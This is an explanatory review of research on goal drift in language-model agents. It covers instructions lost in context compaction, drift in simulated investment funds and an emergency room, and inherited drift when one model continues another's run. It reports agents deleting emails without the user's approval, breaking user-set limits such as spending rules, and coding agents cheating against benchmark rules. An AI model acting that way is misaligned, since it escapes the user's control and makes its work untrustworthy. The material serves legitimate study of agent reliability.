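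These results suggest that lessons are useful when an agent writes them for the task it is about to do. These temporary lessons don't have to state every condition under which they apply, because the agent won't reuse them. The agent also writes them without seeing its earlier lessons, and not seeing them helped GPT-5.4 when it updated its memory after every puzzle. But old lessons may have done harm just because they were irrelevant to new tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from preventing repeated errors. Errors can still return, because bad guidance affects what the agent does and the system keeps the log.

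Discarding everything also loses lessons that are correct and widely useful. The researchers tried keeping only the lessons that GPT-5.5 had approved. On WebShop, this filter raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate with ordinary stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to the system that writes temporary guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. The researchers don't report how much these scores varied between runs, but GPT-5.5's approval evidently did not ensure that a lesson would help with later tasks.

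## Drift away from the assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. An agent can stop following its instructions for at least three reasons, and the right remedy depends on which one applies.

Suppose an accountant tells our bookkeeping agent to investigate every difference between a payment and its invoice, and never to pay a supplier without her approval. The agent may have a wrong belief, such as that the company owes $360, and still pursue the right goal, as Gemini did when it searched *Pokémon Blue* for tea that isn't in the game. It may lose an instruction because a compaction summary leaves out the approval rule. Or it may start to choose differently. After ignoring twenty small differences on a busy day, it ignores the next one too. Correcting the fact would fix the first problem and restoring the rule would fix the second, but in the third case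 the instruction to investigate is still in the agent's context.

### Instructions lost in compaction

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b review an inbox and suggest emails to delete. The user added, "don't act until I tell you to." When the context passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it, and the agent received a short message such as "continue."

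The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The "continue" message came only after compaction and may have encouraged the agent to act, so comparing sessions whose summaries kept or dropped the constraint is better evidence. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had dropped the constraint, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it. When the user restated the constraint straight after compaction, the total fell from 30 sessions to 13.

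*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separated the effect of losing a rule from the effect of context length. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke a rule that was present in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. Across seven models and nine tasks, the violation rate rose from 0% with the rule in context to 30% after one compaction.

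Chen's summaries were deliberately short, so the 30% is a high estimate for agents that keep longer ones. The rule survived 88% of the time when he allowed 300 words, compared with 23% when he allowed 15. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for an organization's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for safety norms that models usually follow because of their training. It caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that many harnesses leave intact. An agent can therefore keep its main goal but lose a limit that the user set in conversation.

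More capable agents also lose such limits. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied coding agents on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. Three rules against cheating forbid copying the original, using the internet, and wrapping or adapting the original instead of doing new work. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but summaries still dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules with Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 with GPT-5.4 and 2.73 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

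The average loss across models grew from 0.92 rules at the first compaction to 1.93 at the tenth. Later summaries are based on earlier ones, so a lost rule cannot return. Some of the increase may also come from which models reached a tenth compaction. The lost rules do not explain the agents' cheating, which began before the first compaction. A developer who watched only task scores could easily miss the loss, since compacting more often hardly affected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

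Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had set 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the limits.

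Wang and colleagues report a much lower average of 17%. They inserted most of their constraints into long histories, many stitched together from separate conversations, so the constraints often had little to do with the surrounding text. They also tested mainly open-weight models. The 81% figure is probably a better guide to coding agents in everyday use, although it covers a single compaction and doesn't measure how often agents broke the rules they had lost.

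Extracting constraints separately from the summary works better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and list the constraints in them, then added this list to each summary. The list contained over 90% of the constraints. On two-choice questions about how to proceed, the share of answers that respected the constraint rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

### A fund manager with two goals

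Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents also drift when their goal stays in view. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, they put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received a budget and a list of stocks. High-emission stocks grew far faster than low-emission ones, so the agent couldn't serve both goals.

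In one setting, news articles and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal without instructing it to switch. For example, a pension fund might complain that environmental investing was costing retirees money. If the agent switched, it received articles praising its new strategy.

The main drift score compares the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal with the share it invests in a baseline run without pressure:

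drift = baseline share − share in the test

If the agent invests 80% in the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. A negative result counts as zero. A second score measures drift through inaction, the agent's failure to sell stocks that no longer fit its goal.

In another setting, the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal for up to 64 steps as a means to its main goal, then return to the main goal without a reminder. The table shows results for both settings. The prompt simply stated the profit goal in the first setting, but strongly emphasized the main goal of low emissions in the second.

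| Model | Drift score under pressure | Drift after pursuing the opposite goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | None in its purchases; slight failure to sell in the hardest runs |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial after a long first phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5–0.6 | Almost none in its purchases; growing failure to sell |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5–0.6 | Substantial after a first phase of 16 steps |

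The high scores under pressure depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Drift under pressure nearly disappeared when the agent was told that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions. With the plainer prompt, the agent may have thought a sensible manager would respond to investors' complaints, so some of the measured drift could be a different interpretation of the job. With emissions as the goal, scores with the plainer prompt were lower, between 0.25 and 0.37.

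Returning to the main goal was harder than keeping to it under pressure, even with the emphatic prompt, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating its first decisions. After buying high-emission stocks for a while, an agent has to do the opposite of what it did in most of its transcript.

### Imitation or length

Drift grew with the length of the first phase, which could be due to the number of tokens or the examples of buying the wrong stocks. To test the effect of length, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than in the original runs, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell.

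Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own messages, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies and tended to be greater in the models that had drifted more in the original runs. They take this as evidence that models imitate patterns in their context, but call it only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test also can't distinguish an agent whose goal has changed from one that has stopped working. A model that copies the nonsense makes no tool calls and buys nothing, so it gets the highest drift score without pursuing any other goal.

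In another test, reported in an appendix, the researchers emptied the agent's context at the end of the first phase but left the system prompt and the fund's investments in place. Drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase. The fund still held the unsuitable stocks, so the transcript seems to have caused most of the drift. Together with the single-token test, this makes the agent's record of its own choices a more likely cause than length alone, though neither test shows how that record influences the model.

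### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models. Under pressure to abandon the profit goal, the newer models all showed practically no drift over 30 steps, while GPT-4o-mini still drifted. The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and gave it to each newer model to continue for 10 steps, with the same goal in the system prompt and continued pressure to abandon it. They repeated this with 10 random seeds.

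The score covers everything the agent holds at a given step, so an agent can bring its score back to zero by selling the wrong stocks. If all the money is invested, the score is the share of it in the wrong stocks.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning usually drifted further from it. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically recognized the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Reasoning models did better overall, as they had in the running-sum experiment, but reasoning did not guarantee recovery.

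In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini pursued a temporary goal of low emissions for 32 steps, then continued for 10 more after it should have switched to profit. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within 10 steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old low-emission stocks. In a related run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B identified two stocks as "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because nobody had told it to sell.

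The new model inherits a portfolio as well as a transcript, and the portfolio is included in this score. A model that doesn't sell may therefore be showing caution about undoing earlier decisions more than a changed goal. Such caution doesn't explain why some models made new purchases that worsened the drift.

A strong tendency to obey the system prompt did not reliably protect a model from inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two from the GPT-5 family, but it was still one of the models most affected by the drift.

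Menon and colleagues compared two system prompts, one of which added that the agent should sell old investments if better ones were available. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only with this more explicit prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse with it, and the other models improved slightly or not at all. The researchers did not test restating the goal after the takeover.

Arike and colleagues saw some agents correct themselves after stating their goal. At the end of one run, GPT-4o described its goal as minimizing emissions and then recommended selling two high-emission stocks it still held. But Claude 3.5 Haiku once recalled both phases of its instructions in detail and still reported that it was choosing stocks purely for their returns. Both examples come from the end of individual runs, so they don't show how much a reminder partway through would help. Restating the constraint reduced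 deletions in the inbox experiment, but in that experiment the constraint was usually missing from the summary.

### Steady behaviour and the assigned goal

Agents can also drift in manner and style. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, had nine models hold long conversations on personal themes. Larger models changed more in how they interacted, and assigning a persona did not necessarily keep a model consistent.

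Later studies don't show a simple link between goal drift and capability. In the 2025 trading simulation, the two more capable models drifted more under pressure with a plain prompt, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least when it had to return to its main goal. The newer models tested in 2026 resisted the original pressure almost completely. These findings are consistent with the 2024 result, because an agent's tone can change while its purchases stay the same.

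An agent can also drift from its goal while staying consistent with its past decisions. In a made-up example, one fund manager agent puts 90%, 70%, 100% and 80% of its budget into the right stocks over four quarters, while another puts in 60%, 20%, 0% and 0%. By the end, the second agent is easier to predict but has abandoned its goal entirely. Someone who judged coherence by how similar each decision was to the previous one would conclude that the second agent was becoming more coherent.

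Menon and colleagues created such a conflict using a model's own past actions. After each model had spent 15 steps maximizing profits, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions and ran it for 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch. In one transcript, Claude ranked the stocks by growth and planned to invest its whole budget in the top two, which would have been a good plan under the old instructions. With extended reasoning, Claude usually noticed the new goal, and in one run it described its earlier purchases as the opposite of its mandate.

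The model's earlier purchases were correct when it made them, and no message announced that the system prompt had changed. The test therefore shows how strongly a consistent history can outweigh a new instruction, not how an agent starts to drift on its own. It also doesn't show that models are influenced more by their own past actions than by another agent's, because the researchers didn't repeat the test with a transcript from a different model.

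The same tendency can keep an agent on its goal if its early decisions were right. A long run without drift is therefore hard to interpret, because the agent may be following its goal or just repeating its earlier actions. A developer can find out which by changing the task so that following the goal requires different actions from those the agent took before, as the trading experiments did.

### From simulated funds to working agents

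Menon and colleagues also tested an emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, or that the models' own values affected the result. "Drift" here meant treating the sickest patients first, so a low score shows obedience to the assigned goal, not necessarily good judgement. These results don't establish a general rate of inherited drift for other work, because each test had only five runs and the results differed so much from those of the trading simulation.

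Both simulations offer two opposed goals and usually make the right action clear. Real tasks often involve trade-offs that make it hard to tell drift from a reasonable change of plan. Real agents are also unlikely to face such constant and explicit pressure. Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already drifted so little in the harder setting. The newest models that Menon and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025.

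These experiments are good evidence that a transcript can lead some models to stray from a goal they can still read, particularly when they continue another agent's work. They don't show that a deployed agent will gradually acquire a new goal of its own. They also cover only goals given in a prompt, not any that a model might have acquired in training. The system prompt stayed in the context throughout, but many working agents receive their task in a user's message, which compaction can shorten or rewrite while the record of the agent's own choices grows. Neither simulation tested an altered task message together with a growing record of choices.
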